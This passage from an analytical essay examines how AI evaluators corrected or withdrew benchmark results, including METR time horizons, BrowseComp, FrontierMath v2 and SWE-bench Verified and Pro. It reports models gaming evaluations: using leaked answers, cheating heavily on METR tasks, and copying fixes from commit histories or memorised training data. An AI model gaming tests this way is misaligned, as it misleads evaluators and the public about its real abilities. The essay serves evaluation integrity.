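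The check on private tasks tested for contamination. About 15% of the suite is public, and a model trained on those tasks could score well on them without having the skill they measure. For most models, dropping the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on one of these tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 had passed none. On three others, the pass rate rose from 25% or 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

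When METR asked, Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. A developer's denial is weak evidence on its own, but Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, which is more persuasive. METR concluded that the scores looked legitimate and that the drop mainly reflected how much a few tasks can move the result, so it kept the published figure. That seems right, although a reader who distrusts public tasks could reasonably use 7 hours 11 minutes instead.

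Task lengths are harder to check. METR compared estimated and actual lengths for tasks that people had completed, and only about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large bias the results of strong models upward. A disproportionate number of the tasks listed as longest will have been overestimated, and a model that passes them gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did.

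METR tried to estimate the effect by adding random errors to the task lengths, of about the size it thought were already there, and refitting the curve on 200 altered datasets for each level of added error. On average, more error meant a longer horizon for Opus 4.6. METR then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error, which was 36% lower than the published one. This method is rough because it extrapolates beyond the data. In the simulations, doubling the error sometimes changed nothing and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. METR couldn't rule out a true effect anywhere between zero and 60%. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

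None of this turned up a second clear mistake. But nearly all the alternatives lower Opus 4.6's horizon, and the lowest figure in the table is almost exactly at 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95% confidence interval. The published 12 hours is a fair result of METR's stated method, but it is near the high end of what reasonable methods produce.

### Whether 20% matters

The March error arguably does not matter. METR's January note puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the note's author, who had helped create the measure, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author saw little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Ordinary conventions matter just as much as the error. Using the arithmetic mean instead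 of the geometric mean to average successful human times would raise those averages by about 25%, enough to cancel a 20% cut.

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 2.3 times below the estimate to 5.5 times above it. A METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The employee counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the suite, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

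The correction hardly changes the assessment of Opus 4.6 alone, and it has little effect on estimated long-run growth. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the best horizons had doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6. The correction matters more when judging whether progress sped up over the last two or three models, because that period may contain only one or two doublings. The penalty widened the gap between weak and strong models, which can look like acceleration.

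Comparing a new model's corrected horizon with an older model's uncorrected one could understate the improvement by up to 20%. METR avoided this in its own data by recalculating all the models together, which is easy to do with a refit.

### The January re-estimate

The January move to Time Horizon 1.1 changed some results much more than the March correction did. For example, it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the new suite and the "modelling error correction" separately, and METR's tests support treating them separately.

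METR changed its evaluation software along with the tasks, replacing its own Vivaria with Inspect, an open-source package from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects, METR ran several models in both systems. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so most of the increase came from the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations.

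The software had some effect on scores. Comparing scores task by task on the old suite, METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did better in Vivaria by a statistically significant margin, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. This is useful to anyone comparing results across the change, and readers could not have seen it if METR had published only the final figures.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding 73 tasks from the effect of repairing old ones, of which 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR would have had to run the old suite with only the repairs to find out how much of GPT-5's 55% change was a correction. The same problem affects the trend over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 left that figure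 unchanged, partly because METR had no new estimates for the earliest models and reused the old ones. For models since 2023, however, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Some of that apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

METR's January estimates were more precise than its earlier ones. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR calculated the January figures before it found the penalty, so the published values of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 still include that error. The corrected values are in METR's current data.

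### Nine answers and eleven questions

Anthropic used both re-marking and rerunning to correct its BrowseComp scores in March 2026. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that a model can answer only by searching the web, and some of the answers have leaked online. A better screen for cheating showed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers in unintended ways.

Anthropic had tested each model both alone and as a multi-agent system, in which one copy of the model assigns research tasks to others. For Sonnet 4.6 working alone, the new screen flagged nine more answers, which Anthropic marked wrong. For the Sonnet 4.6 multi-agent system, it flagged eleven. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those eleven questions, and five answers were still correct. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic likewise marked three answers wrong for the model working alone and reran eleven questions for the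 multi-agent system, where eight answers were still correct.

Because the number of questions is known, anyone can check whether the scores moved by the right amount. Each question is worth 0.079 percentage points.

| Result | Old score | New score | Correct answers lost, from the scores | Correct answers lost, from the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 9 |
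| Sonnet 4.6 multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 7 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four results match exactly. Sonnet's multi-agent score fell by one question more than expected. If five of the eleven answers stayed correct, six were lost, and the new score should be 82.15%. Perhaps only four stayed correct, or Anthropic changed another mark without listing it. One question in 1,266 makes no practical difference, but this check takes a minute and can catch much larger errors.

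Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.6's two scores differently. It marked all nine flagged single-agent answers wrong, which assumes that the model working alone could have found none of them honestly. For the multi-agent setup, it reran the eleven flagged questions, and the model found five of the answers. If the same share applied to the nine, about four would have stood, and the single-agent score would be 74.3% instead of 74.0%. Four may be generous, because the multi-agent system is better at these questions. Using different methods also affects the comparison between the two setups. The system card gives the multi-agent system a lead of 8.1 points, up from 7.9 before the correction. Consistent treatment would have narrowed the lead to 7.7 points, whether Anthropic marked all the flagged answers wrong in both setups or assumed that four of the nine stood.

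These differences are much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 2.4 points either way for a test of this size. Marking cheated answers wrong takes little effort and is a reasonable rule as long as the evaluator applies it to every result it compares.

A bigger limitation is that Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setting. The system card also reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.69% when it could process up to one million tokens (words or pieces of words), 69.67% with three million and 74.01% with ten million. Only the last score has been corrected. Before the correction, going from three to ten million tokens raised the score by 5.1 points, and now it appears to raise it by 4.3. If the three-million-token run contained a similar number of leaked answers, the original 5.1 was closer to the truth. Anthropic disclosed that it had rechecked only one setting, so a careful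 reader can allow for this, but labelling the other scores as unchecked where they appear would have helped other readers.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In the BrowseComp case, the choice between marking answers wrong and running the questions again changed the score by a fraction of a point. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) had the model's raw reasoning to help it detect cheating, but identifying an attempt as cheating did not settle how to count it.

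Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts attempts involving cheating as failures. That gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, slightly below Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for that estimate. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

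Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, passes two honestly, fails two and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. When this happens on several of the longest tasks, the scoring choice determines where the curve crosses 50%.

Discarding the attempts where the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when a task is going badly, that assumption overstates its ability. Discarding them also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting every cheat as a failure is probably too harsh because, as with Anthropic's nine answers, the model might have succeeded without the shortcut.

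METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure follows the rule METR applies to other models, and it's the only one below 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its suite unreliable. An evaluator who needed a single number could have published it and described the rule in a footnote, but that would have put Sol level with Opus 4.6 based on an untested assumption about what Sol could do honestly. To test the assumption, METR would have had to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, and Sol might still have found others.

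## Repairing a faulty benchmark or withdrawing it

To close the loopholes that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, METR would have had to change tasks on which it had already scored many other models. Any fault in the test itself raises this problem. A benchmark's maintainers can fix the faulty tasks and carry on, publish a new version, drop the faulty tasks, or tell everyone to stop using the benchmark. These options differ in how much effort they take and how usable they leave the old scores.

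### What happens to the old scores

Fixing tasks in place works well when only one or two are faulty. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found two faulty problems in January 2026 while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and both faulty problems were in Tier 4, which is research-level.

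The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch repaired two faults. One was in the grader, so Epoch re-marked the stored answers and credited five OpenAI entries with one more solved problem each. The other was in the wording of a problem, which made the old attempts at it useless. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. It then adjusted the scores and raised the version number from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4.

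One problem in 48 is worth 2.1 points, so scores from before and after a fix like this remain comparable for most purposes. The 10% cutoff saved some work, and at worst it left a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem with a score 2.1 points too low. The version number matters because without one, two people can quote different scores for the same model and have no way of finding out why.

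Gabor would like more benchmarks to work this way. A Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, could change only the tasks that the audit of version 2.0 found faulty, and evaluators would rerun models only on those tasks. In practice, new versions often contain entirely new tasks.

Dropping bad tasks takes even less work if the evaluator has kept every model's score on every task. It can then recalculate all the totals without the bad tasks, even for models that can no longer be run, and the new scores are comparable. But the test gets smaller, and often easier, because the hardest tasks are also the hardest to repair. When Epoch AI revised all of FrontierMath later in 2026, it removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the rest.

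If a large share of the tasks needs repair, releasing a new version is cleaner than patching the old one. The old scores stay under the old name, so readers shouldn't mistake them for current ones. The evaluator then has to run models again to fill the new table, which will never include models that their developers have retired. A partial remedy is to compare old and new models on the unchanged tasks, using task-level results the evaluator already has.

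Withdrawing a benchmark makes sense when repair can't remove the fault. For example, correcting wrong answers doesn't help much if models have already seen the answers in training. Withdrawal also ends the series of scores, so it's the most disruptive choice for anyone using the benchmark to track progress.

### From one in twenty to 42%

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. It isn't clear why the two figures differ. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed 10% to be cautious.

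On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human review. It thereby warned readers that the existing scores were probably wrong, a month before it could publish corrected ones.

Version 2 came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts:

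| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch changed or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The list of faulty problems grew during human review, even though the review could also remove false alarms. The first AI pass must therefore have missed a fair number of faults, unless the final count included smaller faults that the first left out.

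The 2024 estimate was too low even though it came from a random sample, which is normally the right way to estimate an error rate. Random sampling gives reviewers a fair selection of problems but doesn't help them notice the mistakes. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the second reviewers found faults in 5%, they caught about one in eight. This figure is rough because the benchmark had fewer problems in 2024 and the reviewers may have meant something different by an error. Still, such a low rate is plausible, because a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days, and a reviewer who reads through a solution without redoing it will probably miss a subtle mistake. An evaluator could measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some known ones in the sample and counting how many they catch.

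### How faulty problems cap the score

Faulty problems in FrontierMath limited how high models could score, as wrong answer keys did in Humanity's Last Exam. For example, one public problem was worded incorrectly, and several models correctly answered the question as written, but their answer, 281718171540, didn't match the key.

Suppose a share *q* of the problems is faulty. If a model solves a share *a* of the sound problems and happens to match the key on a share *m* of the faulty ones, then

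$$\text{score} = a(1-q) + mq$$

FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so *m* should be small, and if it is zero the score can't exceed 1 − *q*. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems were faulty, so the ceiling was about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on those tiers in version 1. If the model matched none of the faulty keys, it had solved about 87% of the 172 sound problems, though a reader would naturally have concluded from the reported score that half of the problems were still too hard for it.

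The same ceiling changes the meaning of an analysis Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch had pooled 127 runs by various models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved at least once. Extrapolating from these runs, it guessed that the share solved would stay below 70% even with unlimited further runs. It assumed that 10% of problems had errors and concluded that about 20% were likely too hard for the models of the day. Epoch also gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

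Given what the audit found, that is the result one would expect from problems with wrong answer keys. The share of problems ever solved was almost the same as the share that were sound. The solved problems and the sound ones surely weren't all the same, since some of the solved problems were probably among those that Epoch later corrected, and some sound ones must have been too hard. Still, many of the problems that seemed beyond the models probably went unsolved because their answer keys were wrong.

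When *m* is close to zero, the ceiling lowers every model's score by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which reported higher scores for all models on version 2 and similar rankings. But the ceiling does narrow the gaps between models. When 43% of the problems are faulty, a ten-point lead on the sound problems becomes a lead of less than six points overall. The repair also raises a strong model's score by more points than a weak one's, so a chart that switches from version 1 to version 2 partway along will exaggerate recent progress.

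### The same model on both versions

Epoch AI scored GPT-5 Pro on both versions of Tier 4. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from late 2025, it solved six of the 48 private problems (13%). The grader fix in January raised this to seven (about 15%). LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies Epoch's data, lists it at 19.5% on version 2, or eight of the 41 remaining private problems.

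About half of this rise comes from the smaller total, since seven solved problems out of 41 would be 17%. This assumes that GPT-5 Pro had solved none of the problems that Epoch removed. The rest comes from one extra problem solved in a fresh run, which could easily be luck rather than an effect of the corrected answers, because GPT-5 Pro had solved six problems in each of its two 2025 runs, but not the same six.

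Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports a much larger jump for GPT-5.5, from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of it to the repair. The later figure seems sound, since The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* also puts the model at about 75% on version 2. But the explanation doesn't quite work. A score of 35.4% is 17 problems out of 48, and 72.5% is 29 out of 40 (one attempt presumably went unscored). Epoch corrected at most 12 of the private problems, so to gain 12 through the repair alone, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve every corrected one.

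A more likely share is the one the model achieved on the unchanged problems, which is 59% if all 17 successes came from those 29 problems. The repair would then explain a rise from 35% to about 59%, and the last 13 or 14 points would come from luck or from a different way of running the model. Luck alone might explain those points, because the standard error on the later score is seven points and the 59% is at least as uncertain. Digital Applied warns that its before and after figures come from different reports, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole difference to a correction.

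### Did the repair work?

High scores are the best evidence that the repair worked, at least on Tier 4. A model that solves a problem honestly will almost never match a wrong answer key, so a near-perfect score means that nearly all the keys are right. According to LLM Reference, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, or 40 of 41, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%. OpenAI has access to some of the problems and their solutions, so the 95% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is more convincing. A model could still get credit for repeating a problem author's mistake. But Tier 4 can't have many wrong keys left, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists no fixes since the release.

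Keeping the old scores separate from the new ones has been harder. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts, Epoch reran only a selection of notable models, so many older ones have no version 2 score. Epoch has kept the version 1 pages online and added "old" to their titles. LLM Reference nevertheless lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6%, a score from April 2026, in a table of almost entirely version 2 results. The model is eleventh in that table, but Digital Applied gives it 78% on version 2, which would put it level with the model in seventh.

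A comparison on the 203 unchanged problems (172 in Tiers 1–3 and 31 in Tier 4) would avoid this, and Epoch already has the scores for every model it has run. The comparison would still need some care, because Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025 and reran only some of the earlier models.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI faced a different kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified and chose to withdraw it. Each task in the SWE-bench family takes a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, and the model has to write the code. The code is graded by tests that come from the project's own fix and are hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail until the problem is solved, and others check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

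Many tests in the first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, rejected good solutions. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then reported SWE-bench Verified scores with nearly every major model release.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or faults in the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

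They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a tool display Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. One of these descriptions mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all of them. The other seven had assorted faults.

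The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 didn't solve them consistently. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems it didn't examine probably include few with overly strict tests, since o3 solved them consistently and their tests must therefore accept at least one solution it can produce. Some could still be faulty if o3 was reproducing the original fix from its training data. So 16.4% is a minimum for the share of problems with overly strict tests, though probably a reasonable estimate. An audit of failures alone can't find tests that are too lenient.

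If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within about 14 problems of it. However, models were passing some problems they shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the problem description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added to the Django web framework around version 4.1.

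To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns and try to draw out details they could have learned only from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of the task's description and solution. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and answers.

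This evidence supports withdrawal much more strongly than the faulty tests do. Engineers could have rewritten or dropped 82 problems, as Epoch AI did with 147, but they couldn't have undone the models' exposure to the other 418. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available.

### Retracting the recommendation

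SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that are meant to be longer and more realistic. When OpenAI recommended Pro, it described checking it only for leaked answers. It found some leaks, but fewer than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI didn't describe any audit of Pro's tests, though Pro takes them from project histories in much the same way as Verified does.

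The objections began the next day. An outsider who had audited 100 random Pro tasks urged people not to switch, because Pro was worse than the benchmark it was replacing. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient, and many barely checked the feature the task asked for. A few tests were wrong. In one task, the project's developers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so a model that did the task correctly would fail them.

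Another outsider audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reports raising this in the benchmark's public repository and getting no reply.

In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, in its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm made the change because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the same loophole that CAIS had found and closed in its own copy.

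OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex explored each project, ran the tests several times and wrote up their findings, and a researcher made the final decision. That review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation roughly five months after making it.

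The faults include the two main kinds from the February audit, along with lenient tests and misleading instructions. In one example from The Decoder, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two.

The 30% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and a filter that looks for suspicious failures will tend to miss tests that are too lenient. Leniency was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents, but it was the most common fault in the random sample of 100. The figure could also be too high. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI doesn't mention including unflagged tasks to check how often the engineers would call a sound task broken. The engineers gave their first opinion before seeing the filter's analysis,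 which reduces this risk somewhat.

The best score on Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, as the agents found, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests can account for about 30 of those passes on the agents' figures and 69 on the engineers'. That leaves at least 26 passes on the agents' figures, or 36 on the engineers', on tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the fix, or looked it up in the commit history.

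Pro is in a worse position than FrontierMath because its faults push scores both up and down, so nobody can tell from the published counts whether 80.3% is too high or too low. FrontierMath's faults nearly all lowered scores, so everyone knew that correcting them would raise the results.

### Whether Pro could have been repaired

OpenAI could withdraw only its recommendation of Pro, because the benchmark isn't its own. Developers may go on reporting Pro scores. Anyone with the marks for each task could also have dropped the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, which is a milder step than withdrawal. That would leave 482 tasks, nearly as many as in Verified. The model that passed 587 tasks would score between 70% and 100% on the remaining ones, depending on how many of the broken tasks it had passed. OpenAI could have worked out the exact figure for its own models in minutes.

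A reduced Pro would be a reasonable stopgap, but there are good reasons not to keep it for long. It would still contain whatever lenient tests the filter missed. Its tasks are public, so more of the answers will end up in training data. And if the true score on the sound tasks is near the top of that range, there is little room left to measure improvement.

Rewriting the tests would take much more work than Epoch AI's repair did. A FrontierMath problem has one right answer, which a mathematician can determine, whereas good tests for a coding task have to accept an unlimited number of valid solutions and reject everything else. Epoch also keeps its problems private and runs the models itself, so it could correct the problems, rerun the models and republish within about a month of its warning. For Pro, the maintainers would have to fix the tasks and then persuade every developer to rerun its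 models.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically as tests, but it didn't name a successor to Pro. In mathematics, Epoch AI has since tried another approach. Models must answer its set of 68 problems with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This removes the need for an answer key, but the problem statements can still be wrong. An AI translated 18 of them into Lean under Epoch's direction, and Epoch warns that some may contain errors.

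### A developer auditing its own test

OpenAI sells coding models, and Verified and Pro both affected how those models looked beside their competitors. It would be reasonable to suspect a company that announces that a test is broken when its own product does badly on it. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored just 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis' index, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Pro was replaced, its overall score went from 65 to 76, and it passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. (CAIS had measured 54.7% on Pro for the older GPT-5.4 with the same scaffold, so the 31 may owe something to how Artificial Analysis ran the test.)

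The way OpenAI chose problems for the February audit could also have favoured its own models. Suppose two models each pass 400 of 500 tasks. They fail 50 of the same tasks, and each fails 50 that the other passes. An auditor reviews only the first model's failures, finds half of each group faulty, and drops those 50 tasks. The first model now passes 400 of 450, or 89%. The second loses 25 passes and has 375, or 83%. This gap appears even if the auditor judges every task correctly. OpenAI chose its 138 problems based only on o3's failures, so a corrected ranking from that audit would have had this bias, though OpenAI never published one. Withdrawing a benchmark avoids this bias, which is an argument for withdrawal when the only available auditor is a competitor.

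The evidence mostly supports OpenAI. It had built Verified itself, and the first leaked answers it reported came from its own model. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI's audit appeared, and for a different reason. The outside audit of the full set is a more direct check. It counted only unsolvable tasks and put their share at 15 to 24%. Excluding tasks whose main fault was leniency, OpenAI's agents flagged about 23% and its engineers about 25%, close to the top of that range. Anyone can also check OpenAI's verdicts on Pro's public tasks. Most FrontierMath problems are private, so its critics have to rely on Epoch AI's account. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI funded its work on the benchmark.

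The objection is stronger about timing, because a developer decides when to audit a test. OpenAI audited Verified only after progress on it had slowed, and published its audit of Pro only after the best score had reached 80%. If OpenAI had checked 20 random Pro tasks before recommending the benchmark in February, it could have expected about six to be broken.

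## Writing and publishing the correction

When an evaluator has corrected a figure or decided to stop using a test, it has to tell the people who relied on the old result. Most of them won't read a long explanation. They want to know whether a number they copied into a chart is still valid.

A usable correction notice names each affected result and gives its old and new values side by side. The old value matters as much as the new one because people search for the figure they remember. The notice also needs its own date and the date the error began, so that readers can tell which copies contain the error. A wrong answer key affects every score since the benchmark came out, but a bug in last month's software update affects only the scores since then.

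The evaluator should describe the cause in a sentence or two, specifically enough that others can check their own work for the same mistake. It should also explain how the error was found, because this helps readers guess what else might be wrong. If a stranger happened to notice one odd chart, perhaps nobody has checked the charts around it. For the same reason, the evaluator should list what it rechecked and what it didn't. It should also state which conclusions still hold. A two-point change may or may not reverse a ranking, and the evaluator can usually work that out faster than anyone else.

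### A sample notice

The example below is based mostly on METR's March 2026 correction of its curve-fitting code. The facts come mainly from METR's full account of the mistake, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the confidence interval comes from Planned Obsolescence. The wording and the promise of a follow-up are invented.

> On March 3, 2026, METR corrected the time horizons of all models on this page. A stray term in the code had made every fitted curve too shallow. The 50% horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, and 80% horizons generally rise. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), which is still the longest METR has measured. A table below gives the old and new values for every model. The error affects all Time Horizon 1.1 figures that METR published from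 January 29 until this correction, so those figures are not comparable with the new ones. METR recalculated the figures from stored results and did not rerun or re-mark any attempts. It is checking its other modelling choices and will publish what it finds.

In its account, METR doesn't explain how anyone spotted the term or when it got into the code, and only METR can supply those details. The January figures already contained the error, so it began no later than January 29, and older figures may have it too.

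### METR's log entry and its full account

On March 3, METR added one line to the update log on its time horizons page: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The log had 17 entries by May, and this is the only one that records a correction. Nearly all the others announce new models.

METR also announced the correction on March 3, the same day as the log entry, in an X post that it links to from its progress report for December to February. The date comes from the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting. The full account followed on March 20.

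| What a reader needs | Log entry, March 3 | Full account, March 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Only the type of mistake | Yes, with the equation |
| Which results | "Our measurements" | All models, in a chart |
| Since when | No | Only the date it ended |
| Old and new values | No | In a chart, without a table |
| Cause | No | The stray term, but not how it got there |
| How METR found it | No | No |
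| What METR rechecked | No | Yes, at length |
| Which conclusions stand | No | Partly |
| Date | Yes | Yes |

The log entry has too little detail to be useful on its own. Someone who had quoted 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would have learned from it that something had changed, but not by how much or in which direction. The March 20 account is far better than what most evaluators would attempt, particularly in its search for further mistakes. But it gives the old values only in a chart, so readers have to estimate them by eye or recover them by running METR's published code and data with the penalty set back to its old strength. The account's title also doesn't mention a correction, which makes it hard to find for someone who wants to know why a number changed.

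The biggest omission from the account of the mistake is whether the doubling time changed. METR had published a doubling time in January using the faulty code, and many readers care more about how fast horizons grow than about any one model's horizon. One sentence would have been enough, even if the figure barely changed.

METR documented its January re-estimate more fully in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which plotted the old and new estimates together and gave the percentage change for each model. The same layout would have suited the March correction.

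An evaluator should also search its own pages for the old numbers. After the May 8 update, the FAQ on METR's page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. The January release had replaced that figure with 214 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes), and the page didn't label the old figure as out of date.

### Where people will see it

Evaluators publish corrections in at least six forms, and each reaches different people.

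A changelog is useful to people who return to a document and want to know what has changed. In Anthropic's system cards it is on page 2, before the abstract, so anyone reading from the start will come across it. But someone who searches the Opus 4.6 card for its BrowseComp score will go straight to page 39 and may never see page 2. Someone looking up a number will see a footnote beside it, but nobody else is likely to notice it.

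A warning at the top of a page or on a chart reaches nearly every visitor, so it is the best form of correction notice for a result that people look up repeatedly. It doesn't reach anyone who downloads the data or reads a copy on another site.

Revising a paper corrects the scientific record, and preprint servers usually keep the earlier versions. But few people reread a paper they have already cited, and citations rarely specify a version.

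A separate post has room to explain the cause of the error and the checks, and other researchers can link to it. It works best when the evaluator links to it from the place where the number appears, as Anthropic did by linking its BrowseComp changelog entry to a blog post. Social media posts spread fastest and reach many of the journalists and forecasters who repeated the original figure, but they become hard to find within a week.

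An error that changes a conclusion needs more than one form of correction. A sensible minimum is a mark beside the number and a dated log entry, both linked to a fuller explanation. The evaluator should also post the correction wherever the original figure became known. If a score became famous through a chart on X, a footnote in a PDF won't reach most of the people who saw it. For a change of a tenth of a point, the log entry alone is enough.

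### Anthropic's changelogs

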